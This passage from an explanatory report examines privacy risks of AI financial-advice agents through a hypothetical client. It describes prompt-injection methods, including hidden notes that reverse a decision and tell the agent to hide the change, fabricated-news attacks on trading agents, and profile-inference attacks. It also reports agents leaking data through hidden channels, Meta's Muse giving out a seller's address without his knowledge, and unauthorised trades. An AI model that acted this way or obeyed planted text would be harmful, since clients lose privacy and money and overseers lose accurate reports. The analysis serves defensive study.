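Knowing the approximate price as well raised the risk of identification by 22% on average. Blurring the data gave only limited protection. *Unique in the shopping mall* also reports a test that grouped shops into clusters of 350, dates into 15-day windows and prices into broad bands. Four purchases then identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%. Women and people with high incomes were easier to identify, and how people divided their time among shops best distinguished the groups.

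These figures measure how many people are unique in the file, but a real attacker must also know that the person is in it. If the file covers only part of the population, the single match might be someone else. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018) attributes the result to poor anonymisation. It recommends k-anonymity, which means altering records until each one matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might know. The original card data was not available, so the paper's test used a data set with a similar structure.

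Both sides accept that deleting names is not enough. K-anonymity is reasonable for a bank publishing data for research, but it does little for automated advice because the adviser needs Ana's own balances and debts. Blending her record with those of 19 other people would make the advice worse.

Later work found that the risk varies with how often people's activity is recorded. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), which used the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, one known place and time singled out about 13% of people and two singled out about 97%. *Expanding the attack surface* found people less identifiable from online grocery purchases than from location data. It suggests one reason is that the grocery data had about one purchase per person every two weeks, while the location data had 51 points a week. The risk from a card that Ana uses every day probably falls between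 the two.

Financial records can also help identify people in other data sets. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) examined health records without names for a 10% sample of patients and found that a patient's own bank could easily identify them from the payments in the records. Ana's bank has the date and amount of every clinic payment. Any app with two years of her transactions has these details too and could attempt the same match.

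### Inferring a hidden profile from an agent's choices

When an agent deals with other people on Ana's behalf, they can study its choices. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, measured how much an outsider could learn this way. The attacker is someone the agent is meant to deal with, such as a service provider. It can send ordinary requests and read the agent's replies and visible actions, but it cannot see the user's account or the agent's memory and may not ask the agent to reveal them. It tries to recover the user model, the information the system has kept about the user and draws on when making decisions.

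UMPeek examines the choices an agent makes when a request leaves them open. If someone asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and it suggests vegetarian places, UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then changes the task, perhaps by asking for catering, again without mentioning diet. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one counts against it. UMPeek keeps only claims that at least one choice supports and none contradicts, and it picks each new request to settle whatever is still uncertain.

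For Ana, the attacker might be a company selling investments. Her agent turns down a five-year bond for a fund she can sell any day, and later chooses an instant-access savings account over a fixed-term one that pays more. UMPeek could infer that she expects to need cash soon. It would not infer that she has cancer, because it limits each claim to what the choice behind it shows, but a salesperson reading the result could guess that.

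Li and colleagues ran 16,323 test interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the results from 0 to 1 using F1, which rewards finding stored facts and penalises wrong claims. The UMPeek attack scored 0.619, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. On a smaller balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it adapted its questions and 0.281 when it asked a fixed series of about the same length. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

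The researchers then tested UMPeek on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and at most three requests. UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the best rival 0.180, although the margins of error overlapped on Google's service. The tests covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service remembered each one. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, revealed the remembered fact in its first reply in all 25 cases chosen. But it had kept only 28 of the 206 facts they checked, and this forgetting protected users better than any of the defences did.

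Li and colleagues tested three of those defences. PrivacyChecker judges whether each reply is appropriate to disclose. After 16 follow-ups, it let UMPeek recover about 65% as much as it could with no defence. A second defence, which reasons about how the requester might use a reply, left about 90%. The strongest compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without information about the user, and withholds choices once the total difference becomes too large. It cut recovery to roughly 38% of the undefended level, but agents performed worse at their tasks. On one multiple-choice test they scored 0.48 with it, against 0.66 and 0.68 with the other two.

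That exposure is hard to avoid, because the attacker infers client details from the same differences that make advice personal. An adviser that ignored Ana's income would reveal nothing about it. *One Size Fits None* found that models' recommendations follow the client's stated risk tolerance and barely respond to age or income, so today's investment recommendations may expose her risk tolerance much more than the rest of her profile. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not report results for investment advice.

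Negotiation gives an outsider an even clearer view. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) gives the example of an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, so the shrinking increases point to its limit. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, attackers who had studied past bargaining estimated the budget closely about 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a naive guess. Adding random variation to the offers cut the attackers' success rate to between 33% and 40%, while the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 97% to 90%. The random variation draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one fact. But the attackers had trained only on offers without the randomness, so the results probably overstate how well the defence works. Ana's agent might face this problem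 when haggling over an adviser's fee or a mortgage rate.

### Who is placed to observe

Ana's broker sees the most, because it has her name, her holdings and every order. It can tell from its own records that she has sold $45,000 of stocks. Her bank sees her spending, and an AI company with read access to both accounts can combine this information.

A trading venue usually knows which broker sent an order but not which client is behind it. In ordinary markets, only brokers, regulators and some researchers can see a trader's identity, according to Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*. But Zhai cites research showing that brokers leaked the identity of a fund that was selling its holdings, which let their other clients trade against it.

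Some newer venues, such as Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange for derivatives, publish every order, cancellation and trade under a lasting wallet address. Zhai collected 14.3 million orders from 147,113 wallets in July 2026 and ranked the busiest by how prices moved after they traded. The ranking held up reasonably well over the next ten days, and following the top wallets improved forecasts of the next second's price. Someone like Ana trades far too rarely for others to profit by following her. But if her agent traded there and anyone learned her address, perhaps because she paid a friend from it, that person could read her whole trading history on the exchange. A few known trades might also be enough to find her address, just as a few purchases were enough to identify people in the card records.

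Copy-trading services automatically repeat one customer's trades in followers' accounts. A follower who copies Ana in proportion would go from 65% to 40% in stocks when she does, so they could calculate her γ from their own account. This would work even if the service hid her name and portfolio size, though a follower who didn't know who she was would learn only that some stranger had become more cautious.

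Network operators can see that Ana is using an agent even when they cannot read its messages. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that patterns in encrypted traffic reveal which agents a person uses, and that regular use of, say, a debt-advice agent reveals something about their life. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) identified which of nine kinds of task was under way 66% of the time, against 11% by chance, without reading the contents of the messages between agents. The same method was 92% accurate on ordinary traffic between the parts of large web services.

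## How agents leak client data in ordinary use

The software Ana's adviser uses can disclose her illness to outsiders directly, so they don't need to infer it. This can happen during a routine task, with no attacker involved, when an agent puts more into a message or search than the task needs. But advice requires sharing client data, so deciding which transfers are leaks takes some care.

### What counts as a leak

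Contextual integrity is Nissenbaum's view that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a full statement of such a norm has five elements: whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms of sharing, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "required by law". A leak is a flow that breaks one of these norms. Three flows of Ana's data show how the test works.

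| Element | Tax bracket | Illness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Ana's | Ana's | Ana's |
| Sender | Agent choosing her funds | Agent updating her records | Agent answering messages for her |
| Recipient | Market-data service | Everyone who can open her client file | Her former spouse |
| Type of information | Tax | Health | Wealth |
| Terms of sharing | For use in her advice | In confidence, to plan for costs | In confidence |
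| Leak? | Yes | Depends on who can open the file | Yes, unless a court has ordered it |

An agent leaks data if it sends Ana's tax bracket to a market-data service, which only needs to know which fund the agent is asking about. Sending the same bracket to the software that estimates her tax on a sale would be proper. The agent does need her bracket to compare ordinary bonds with bonds issued by US states and cities, which usually pay interest free of federal tax. If she pays 22%, a tax-free yield of 3.5% is worth as much to her as a taxable yield of about 4.5%. But the agent can request both yields and do that calculation itself. The harm from this leak is small, since millions of people share her bracket.

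The note about Ana's illness is harder to judge. A colleague covering for her adviser needs to know why her portfolio holds so much cash, and the firm may have to record what it took into account. But the note becomes a leak if the firm's insurance sales staff can open it, because Ana mentioned the illness so that her adviser could plan for the costs. Access can also change long after the agent writes the note, for instance when another company buys the firm. Takeovers are one reason Nissenbaum has become more open to a sixth element, how the recipient uses the data.

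Sharing Ana's balance with her former spouse would normally seem a clear breach of her privacy, but it may be proper if a court settling the divorce has ordered her to disclose her finances.

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, however much is shared, rather than as secrecy or even data minimisation. She presumes in favour of established norms, but a new practice can override them if it better serves the people affected, wider values and the purpose of the setting. She illustrates purpose with medicine, where patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors. Financial clients who fear exposure may likewise hide debts and get worse advice.

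The theory is hard to apply to agents because many of their data flows have no established norm. People have a rough sense of what an adviser may tell an accountant, but not of what one company's agent may tell another's. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), the relevant settings and norms may be hard to identify in advance because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services. Researchers disagree about whether the theory needs to be revised or just applied differently.

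In papers on trading agents, "information leakage" often means that a language model remembers past prices from its training text. This can inflate its results in a backtest, which runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Such leakage misleads investors about an agent's skill but doesn't expose client data. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents built on a model whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared a period in 2021 with one in late 2024, when the market rose by about the same amount. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, which the model couldn't have memorised.

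### Where the data goes during one task

Suppose Ana asks whether she is taking too much risk, and the service replies that she should move about $33,000 from stocks into bonds. A reviewer checking this answer would find no privacy problem, because it goes only to Ana and contains only her own information.

That check was enough when a language model only answered questions, because a firm could protect privacy by filtering the answer, as Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*. But an agent passes data through many places before it answers. An internal channel is a place where an agent system passes or stores data out of the user's sight, and Ana's question could send her data through five of them.

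**Text given to the model.** The agent may load two years of transactions to answer one question about risk. The company running the model then receives records of the clinic payments and details about other people, such as the friends who send Ana money. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said that an agent with access to a credit card takes in its whole history within seconds. Withdrawing access later doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Even when loading the data is legitimate, every later step can repeat any of it.

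**Messages between agents.** Some services use one agent to coordinate and others to research funds or calculate tax. The easiest way for the coordinator to tell the researcher what to look for is to forward Ana's whole profile, but the researcher needs only the amount and how soon she will want the money. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a real healthcare system that returned an appointment confirmation containing no private data, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

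**Tool calls.** The company that runs a tool receives whatever the agent puts in the request. In the earlier fund search example, that could include Ana's illness. Tool calls are the channel most likely to take data outside the firm.

**Memory.** An agent may store a note such as "client is ill, keep cash available" for later sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that the agent can reveal such a note to a different user. If Ana's firm kept one memory for all its clients and her former spouse were also a client, the agent could use her note while advising him.

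**Logs.** Developers record what an agent reads, writes and requests so they can find faults. Because logs also capture the model's written reasoning, they can contain facts the agent considered but decided not to send. Anyone with access to the logs, including an outside monitoring company, can read those facts. Ren and colleagues want firms to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct each decision, which would expose more client data through logs.

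Common software for building agents does little to limit these flows. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed four popular packages and found none that filtered messages between agents by default. In MetaGPT, every agent could see every message, and in AutoGPT, any step of a task could read anything in memory.

### AgentLeak: measuring the hidden channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues published the AgentLeak benchmark in February 2026 to measure how much private data passes through such channels. It has 1,000 invented scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The finance scenarios include portfolio management, identity checks and lending decisions. Each scenario gives the agents a store of private facts, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two specialists rated how necessary each fact was. The benchmark counts a leak whenever a fact the task doesn't need appears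 in a channel.

The researchers ran every scenario on five models, first with one agent and then with two, one of which delegated work to the other. After they discarded failed runs, 4,979 pairs remained. To find leaks, they planted unique markers, searched for patterns such as card numbers, and had another language model look for paraphrases. Paraphrases made up 82% of the leaks they detected. For example, an agent might write that an account holds more than $50,000 instead of giving the exact balance, which a search for the exact number would miss.

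With a single agent, the final answer leaked private data in 43.2% of runs. With two agents, the final answer leaked it in 27.2% of runs, but the messages between the agents leaked it in 68.8% and their shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of these three leaked private data in 68.9% of the two-agent runs.

| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages leaked | Answer clean, leak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
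| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The last column gives the share of runs that leaked data, but not in the final answer. The paper describes this as missing 41.7% of violations, but that is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Out of every 100 runs, about 69 leaked, and 27 of those leaked in the final answer. A reviewer who read only the final answers would have missed the other 42, or about 60% of the runs that leaked. In a separate test, filtering final answers cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the rate in messages and memory at 31%.

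Finance had the lowest rate of leaks in final answers, at 19.8%. But in 44.9% of finance runs, data leaked elsewhere even though the final answer was clean.

The researchers also measured leaks through tool calls and logs, using only 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of those scenarios, depending on the model, and private data appeared in their logs even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, leaked data through tool calls in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%.

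In the half of the main scenarios that had no attacker, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs, almost the same as in the rest, so ordinary operation was enough to produce most of the leakage. The exact rate is less certain, because messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs in a smaller test of the four software packages, also without attackers. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of attackers, but their 69.3% figure also comes from runs without attackers. The choice of scenarios probably had a large effect. In the separate filter test, final answers leaked more often than messages and memory when there was no filter, the reverse of the main pattern.

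The benchmark is also stricter than contextual integrity, the theory El Yagoubi and colleagues cite as their basis. They count any unnecessary fact in a message as a leak, even if both agents run on the same firm's computers and nobody else reads it. Nissenbaum would first ask who received the fact and on what terms. The researchers accept that their figures measure oversharing and that not every case is a breach of confidentiality. They count every case because data in messages and memory can later end up in logs or reach an intruder. For Ana, a message that stays inside her adviser's firm matters much less than a tool call to an outside company, which the researchers tested less thoroughly.

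### A portfolio system with flaws built in

AgentLeak also includes a demonstration close to Ana's case. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a portfolio-management system in which three agents acted as a research analyst, a financial analyst and an investment adviser. The agents handled clients' bank account numbers, tax brackets and trade histories, and could request market data and use a calculator.

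The researchers deliberately built three flaws into the system. They wrote clients' personal details into the agents' instructions, supposedly to personalise the advice. They had the agents pass each client's full financial profile to one another. They also added a compliance step that told the agents to check bank account numbers with the calculator tool. A developer could plausibly make any of these mistakes. The last is the easiest to avoid, because ordinary software can check whether an international account number is valid with a short, fixed calculation, without using a model.

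Each of the five models ran the system once and leaked between five and eight items, none of them in the final answer. Every model leaked three items in messages, one in memory and one in a tool's reply. These uniform results suggest that the leaks came from the system's design, as the researchers intended. The models differed only in what they sent to tools. Mistral Large leaked three items that way and GPT-4o none, although the paper says that all the models sent sensitive data to external tools. Because each model ran only once and the flaws were planted in advance, the demonstration can't show how often real portfolio systems leak. It does show that account numbers can pass through places no client sees even when the final advice contains none.

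### Models that know the norm and break it

All five models tested in AgentLeak date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. Greater capability may not reduce leaks, though, because models often break privacy norms they understand. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, asked models whether a disclosure was acceptable and then had them act in the same situation. They did much better on the questions than in their actions.

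*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that a simple calculation on the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could separate appropriate from inappropriate sharing. The same model still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios.

Tests of larger, more recent models found the same gap. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) gave agents access to a simulated user's email, calendar and notes and set them 5,873 tasks, in sequences of about six. Each private fact had a list of people allowed to know it. The agents could not see these lists and had to work out from the situation who was allowed to know each fact, as a human assistant would. Every task could be completed without a leak.

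Depending on the model, between 68.1% and 89.5% of tasks had no leaks. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened in tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who judged the agent by its results would see little sign of them.

The researchers then had each model plan before acting, considering who would receive each fact, what the recipient already knew and what the recipient could work out from it. This cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%, though some models completed noticeably fewer tasks. The models themselves hadn't changed, so they evidently already understood much of what they needed to but didn't apply it during tasks. The planning instructions may also have taught them something. Simply telling the models to protect privacy changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with that instruction.

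*CI-Work* (2026), a study of workplace agents, found that neither larger models nor deeper reasoning resolved the conflict between being useful and protecting privacy. This is compatible with Staab and colleagues' finding if general reasoning goes mostly into completing the task, while their method directs reasoning toward the recipients.

Some subtle leaks remained even with planning. In one, an agent told a hospital's debt-collection office about a "medical hardship". The phrase is vague to most readers, but the hospital could match it against its own clinical records. Ana's agent could make the same mistake if it wrote to her mortgage lender about a "change in health" and the lender could also see her payments to the clinic.

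The most recent models still leak on difficult tasks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. All 12 completed more than 93% of the tasks, but leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software also made a difference, with Claude Opus 5 leaking in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

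These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The tasks also encouraged oversharing without asking for private data, for example by requesting a briefing that a reader could understand on its own. Comparing types of data within the test is more informative. Agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time but credit-card information only 17.1% of the time. They seem to recognise data that people usually treat as secret but miss facts that are private because of the situation. Ana's request to avoid alcohol, pork and interest would look like a preference, though it reveals her religion.

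*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents were more likely to disclose private information after seeing other agents do so, even without an attack. The same could happen in an advice service where several agents share a conversation.

Nearly all these benchmarks rely on automated judges, as *PrivacyAlign* (2026) notes of earlier ones. Staab and colleagues, for instance, used Gemini 3 Flash to judge leaks in situations it had helped write. They checked samples by hand, but the judge's mistakes could still shift the reported leak rates. None of the studies examined real clients using a real advice service.

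### The Muse address case

In late September 2026, such a failure brought a buyer to a user's home. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, was using Muse, Meta's new AI agent, to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Grantham-Philips, Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer came late at night, and Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

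Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported on 28 September that Meta was investigating and that it was not yet clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Muse also mistakenly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price for a different item, and Meta acknowledged that error.

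Under contextual integrity, the problem with Muse sharing the address was the terms on which it did so. The recipient and the type of information were not unusual, since sellers often give buyers their address. But a seller normally does this after agreeing to a particular visit at a time when he expects to be at home, and a general permission granted during setup is a poor substitute for that decision. A test based only on consent is less useful here because it would find nothing wrong.

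The same failure could easily occur in financial advice. If Ana let an agent negotiate a new mortgage, lenders would expect to see her income and debts at some point. She would probably want to choose which lender saw them and when, rather than have the agent send them to every company that quoted a rate.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an advice service leaks one of Ana's private facts in 0.5% of sessions. That rate is an assumption, since no one has published a reliable figure for services like hers. It means that 99.5% of sessions are clean. If each session is independent of the others, the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

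1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Two hundred sessions is about four a week for a year. The chance of at least one leak passes 50% after 139 sessions. To keep that chance to 5% over all 200, the service would have to leak in no more than about one session in 3,900.

Real sessions aren't fully independent. When Guo and colleagues benchmarked Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 32.5% of tasks leaked in a single run and 46.0% leaked at least once in five runs. If the runs had been independent and every task equally likely to leak, the five-run figure would have been 86%. Some tasks leaked nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating a task added fairly little risk.

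Risks added up much faster across different tasks. In Staab and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a leak in 83.4% of individual tasks but in only 37.8% of sequences. If leaks were independent, about 34% of six-task sequences would have been leak-free. Ana's risk probably grows more slowly than the formula implies if she runs the same portfolio check every month, but the formula is likely to be closer if she asks about her mortgage one day and her retirement or taxes the next.

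Whether leaks occur independently across sessions affects how they are spread among clients, but not how many to expect. If 0.5% of sessions leak data, a firm with 1,000 clients who each use the service 200 times should expect about 1,000 leaks. If the sessions are independent, about 633 clients will have at least one leak. If they are not, all 1,000 leaks could fall on the same five clients, perhaps because something unusual in their files triggers a leak in every session.

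## How outsiders obtain client data

A thief who wants Ana's file can mislead the agent that handles it, pretend to be Ana or a colleague of her adviser, or break into the adviser's firm or one of its suppliers. Only misleading the agent depends on AI. The others are much older, and criminals used them in every breach below whose cause is public.

### Text that an agent mistakes for instructions

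Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the firm's instructions, Ana's question, her transactions and any article the agent fetches all reach the model as one long text. Developers train models to give priority to the firm and the client, but this only makes a model less likely to obey instructions from a stranger. Well-written ordinary software separates instructions from data more firmly. If someone types a command into the "name" field of a bank's form, the database stores it as a name.

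*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a set of security tests for personal AI assistants, includes 100 tasks in which an honest user makes a reasonable request and the attack is in the file or message that the agent has to read. Some of the documents end with a hidden note that reverses the recorded decision, for instance from a denial to an approval, with an instruction not to mention the change. An assistant that follows the note gives the user a false summary with no sign that anything is wrong.

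A trading agent has to read text written by strangers, because it trades on news, company filings and social-media posts. An advice agent that never trades still reads fund websites and emails. Even a client's bank statement may contain a stranger's words, since a person who sends the client a dollar can often write the message that appears beside the payment. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in financial technology, ranks injection through outside documents as the most serious form of prompt injection in finance, because the attacker doesn't need access to the client's conversation with the agent.

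### Three conditions that make theft possible

*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of how agents give away secrets, describes three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: the agent has private data, reads untrusted text, and can act on the outside world. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. An old robo-adviser has Ana's profile but reads only her answers to its form. A research agent that reads the news but has no client data cannot leak any. An agent that has Ana's file and reads the news, but can only show its answers to her, has no obvious way to send her data to a thief. However, if the app automatically loads web links or images from those answers, the web addresses can carry her data out.

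Advice agents tend to acquire these abilities gradually. Ana connects her accounts so that the agent can judge her risk, and the developer later adds web search so that it can look up funds. Search supplies both of the missing conditions, because it brings in pages that strangers wrote and sends out queries that the agent writes. Limiting the agent to read access doesn't solve the problem, since an assistant that can see Ana's accounts and search the web meets all three conditions even if it can't move her money.

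### How often the attacks succeed

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, office, travel and messaging software, was for a while the usual test of prompt injection, but it is now mostly of historical interest. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence, found that no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under AgentDojo's default instructions. This doesn't show that the agent recognised every attack, because it often put off financial actions whose details were unclear, and stopping to ask a question may block an attack the agent hasn't noticed.

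*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replacement for the banking tasks. It simulates 31 financial workplaces, covering lending, insurance, payments, securities and other areas, with databases that an agent can change. The researchers planted 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations and attacked each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a prohibited result in the simulated business, so an alarming reply alone did not count. The table shows six of the ten models.

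| Model | All 856 attacks | 136 securities and investment attacks | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 53.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 19.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 2.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 26.2% |

The last column matters most to a client, because an attacker who fails can try another technique. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted more than 92% of individual attacks, yet 22 of the 107 weaknesses were exploited by at least one technique. Yang and colleagues also tested filter models from OpenAI and Meta that screen messages for attacks. None gave robust protection, and catching more attacks meant blocking more legitimate business.

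FinVault is an imperfect measure of data theft. Only 12% of the weaknesses it tests involve leaking information, and the rest are failures such as fraudulent approvals. About three-quarters of the attacks use methods such as role-playing, emotional pleas and false claims of authority, which resemble a dishonest customer talking to the agent more than a planted article. All ten models tested are older than the current generation.

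Newer models resist crude attacks much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a model it had in production four months earlier, according to Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. But a low failure rate on familiar attacks may not predict how a model handles unfamiliar wording. In *The Framing Gap*, agents were told not to reveal a secret. Ten classes of attack succeeded 19.5% of the time against a small Llama model, 10.0% against GPT-4o mini and never against GPT-4o. When the researchers presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, their strongest wordings succeeded against GPT-4o every time, and five of the six models showed a similar gap. The researchers chose those wordings, so 100% is not an estimate of everyday risk.

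An attack that rarely works can still expose many clients' data when one piece of text reaches many agents. If the advice agents of 50,000 clients read the same planted article and the attack works on one in 1,000, the article would expose 50 clients' data.

### Outsiders who simply ask

An attacker may not need to inject any instructions. Shim and colleagues studied outsiders who deal with an agent openly, through ordinary messages and shared documents. In their running example, a woman seeks her former husband's mental-health diagnosis from another person's agent. Ana's former spouse could similarly send her adviser's agent a partly completed shared document about dividing the couple's savings, with a blank space for the adviser's notes. The agent might explain there that Ana needs extra cash because she is ill. It would be treating the task as joint paperwork and might not recognize it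 as a request for her health information.

In another attack, the outsider mixes true and false statements in a document and asks the agent to clean it up. The entries the agent refuses to delete are the true ones. In a third, the outsider asks for the information in one place and collects it in another, so the agent doesn't connect the two.

Shim and colleagues tested these attacks on a defence that instructs the agent to follow a strict sequence of identity and consent checks. Older attacks, including faked messages of consent, had obtained between 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items against this defence, while the new attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6%. The checks begin when the agent recognises a request for information, and the new attacks do not look like one. On a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion, the clean-up attack extracted 34.7% of private items despite PrivacyChecker,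 which judges whether each disclosure is appropriate. Both defences leave the decision to a model that reads what the attacker writes. Shim and colleagues' own defence, a form of information-flow control, makes the decision in software outside the model and reduced leakage on that agent to zero.

### Changing a trade without stealing anything

Outsiders can also mislead a trading agent into buying or selling, which is a different harm from exposing client data. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested an agent that ran mainly on GPT-4o mini and traded 15 US stocks, over about 10,000 decisions. The attacker could only post in public. Attempts to override the agent's instructions changed 14% of its decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. Two invented reports of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks.

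The agent responded to signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or a note of urgency from one of the most effective reports, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the false claim was the same. Larger models helped against some kinds of fake evidence, but plain false reports still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. The rate was 74% when several agents debated the news and 9% when agents reported to a central one.

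If Ana's agent sold her shares because of a false report, she could lose money, but the attacker would neither need nor learn any information about her. Thousands of other agents may act on the same post. The 14% figure measures how often injected instructions changed an order, so it isn't evidence that her data is safe. An agent could leave its order unchanged and still send her profile to a stranger.

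Unauthorised trades fall between manipulation and theft, because the attacker makes the agent exceed its permissions. In a test that Ren and colleagues review, an agent accepted all 36 attempts to make it trade without authorisation. With the rules written into its prompt, it still accepted 20. It accepted none when separate software had to authorise each trade, and that software approved all eight valid trades. The test was small, and its designers presented it only as a demonstration of the mechanism.

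### Impersonating staff: the Betterment breach

The best-documented breach at a robo-adviser began on 9 January 2026 with a phone call to a Betterment employee. According to the company's *Security Incident Report*, the caller used a false caller ID, "Betterment IT", and persuaded the employee to hand over login details and a one-time passcode. The intruder used these to register a new device and reached the page from which staff open many of the company's applications.

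The intruder had access from 13:31 to 18:18. At 17:46 the intruder sent about 460,000 customers a fake cryptocurrency offer in Betterment's name, and staff declared an incident 17 minutes later. The intruder had therefore been inside for more than four hours before the message exposed the breach. Betterment says it reimbursed customers who lost money and that it did not negotiate with the criminal group that demanded payment. The group posted the stolen data on 23 January.

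The intruder never reached the systems that hold customer accounts and place trades, because those accept only devices that Betterment manages, even when the password is right. The marketing and operations software lacked this protection, and the intruder took data from it on about 1.4 million customers and business contacts. In most cases the data was only a name or a name and email address. Betterment (2026) said three days after the break-in that the data also included some physical addresses, phone numbers and birthdates.

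Malwarebytes' *Betterment data breach might be worse than we thought* (2026) examined some of the leaked files and found one with detailed records on 181,487 people, about 13% of the total, which is consistent with Betterment's description. The file contained retirement-plan details, meeting notes and financial needs, such as a request to borrow against investments to buy a house. It also listed employers, job titles and possible sales, so some of these people may be business contacts who never invested with the firm.

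For Ana, a leak of that file would probably be worse than a leaked balance. If an adviser recorded that she might stop work early because of treatment, the note could sit in sales and messaging software, outside the protections on her portfolio. A caller who knew about it could also easily pose as someone at the firm.

Betterment's advice is automated, but nothing in its account suggests that AI played a part. The caller deceived a person.

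The lender Figure suffered a similar attack the same month, after an employee gave someone access. Have I Been Pwned's *Figure Data Breach* counts more than 900,000 email addresses in the stolen data, along with names, phone numbers, addresses and dates of birth. At the brokerage LPL Financial, phishing messages put malware on advisers' devices in November 2025. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the intruders made unauthorised transactions and transfers in some client accounts. LPL notified 1,581 affected clients and took steps to restore the accounts.

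Criminals can also obtain client data by impersonating a government. *Revolut's breach began with a stolen government password* (Pape, 2026) traces the breach, which affected about 680 customers, to the channel through which the finance app receives legal requests. An agent that answered such requests would face the same problem, because a false request sent from a stolen official login looks like one the firm must obey.

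### Impersonating the client

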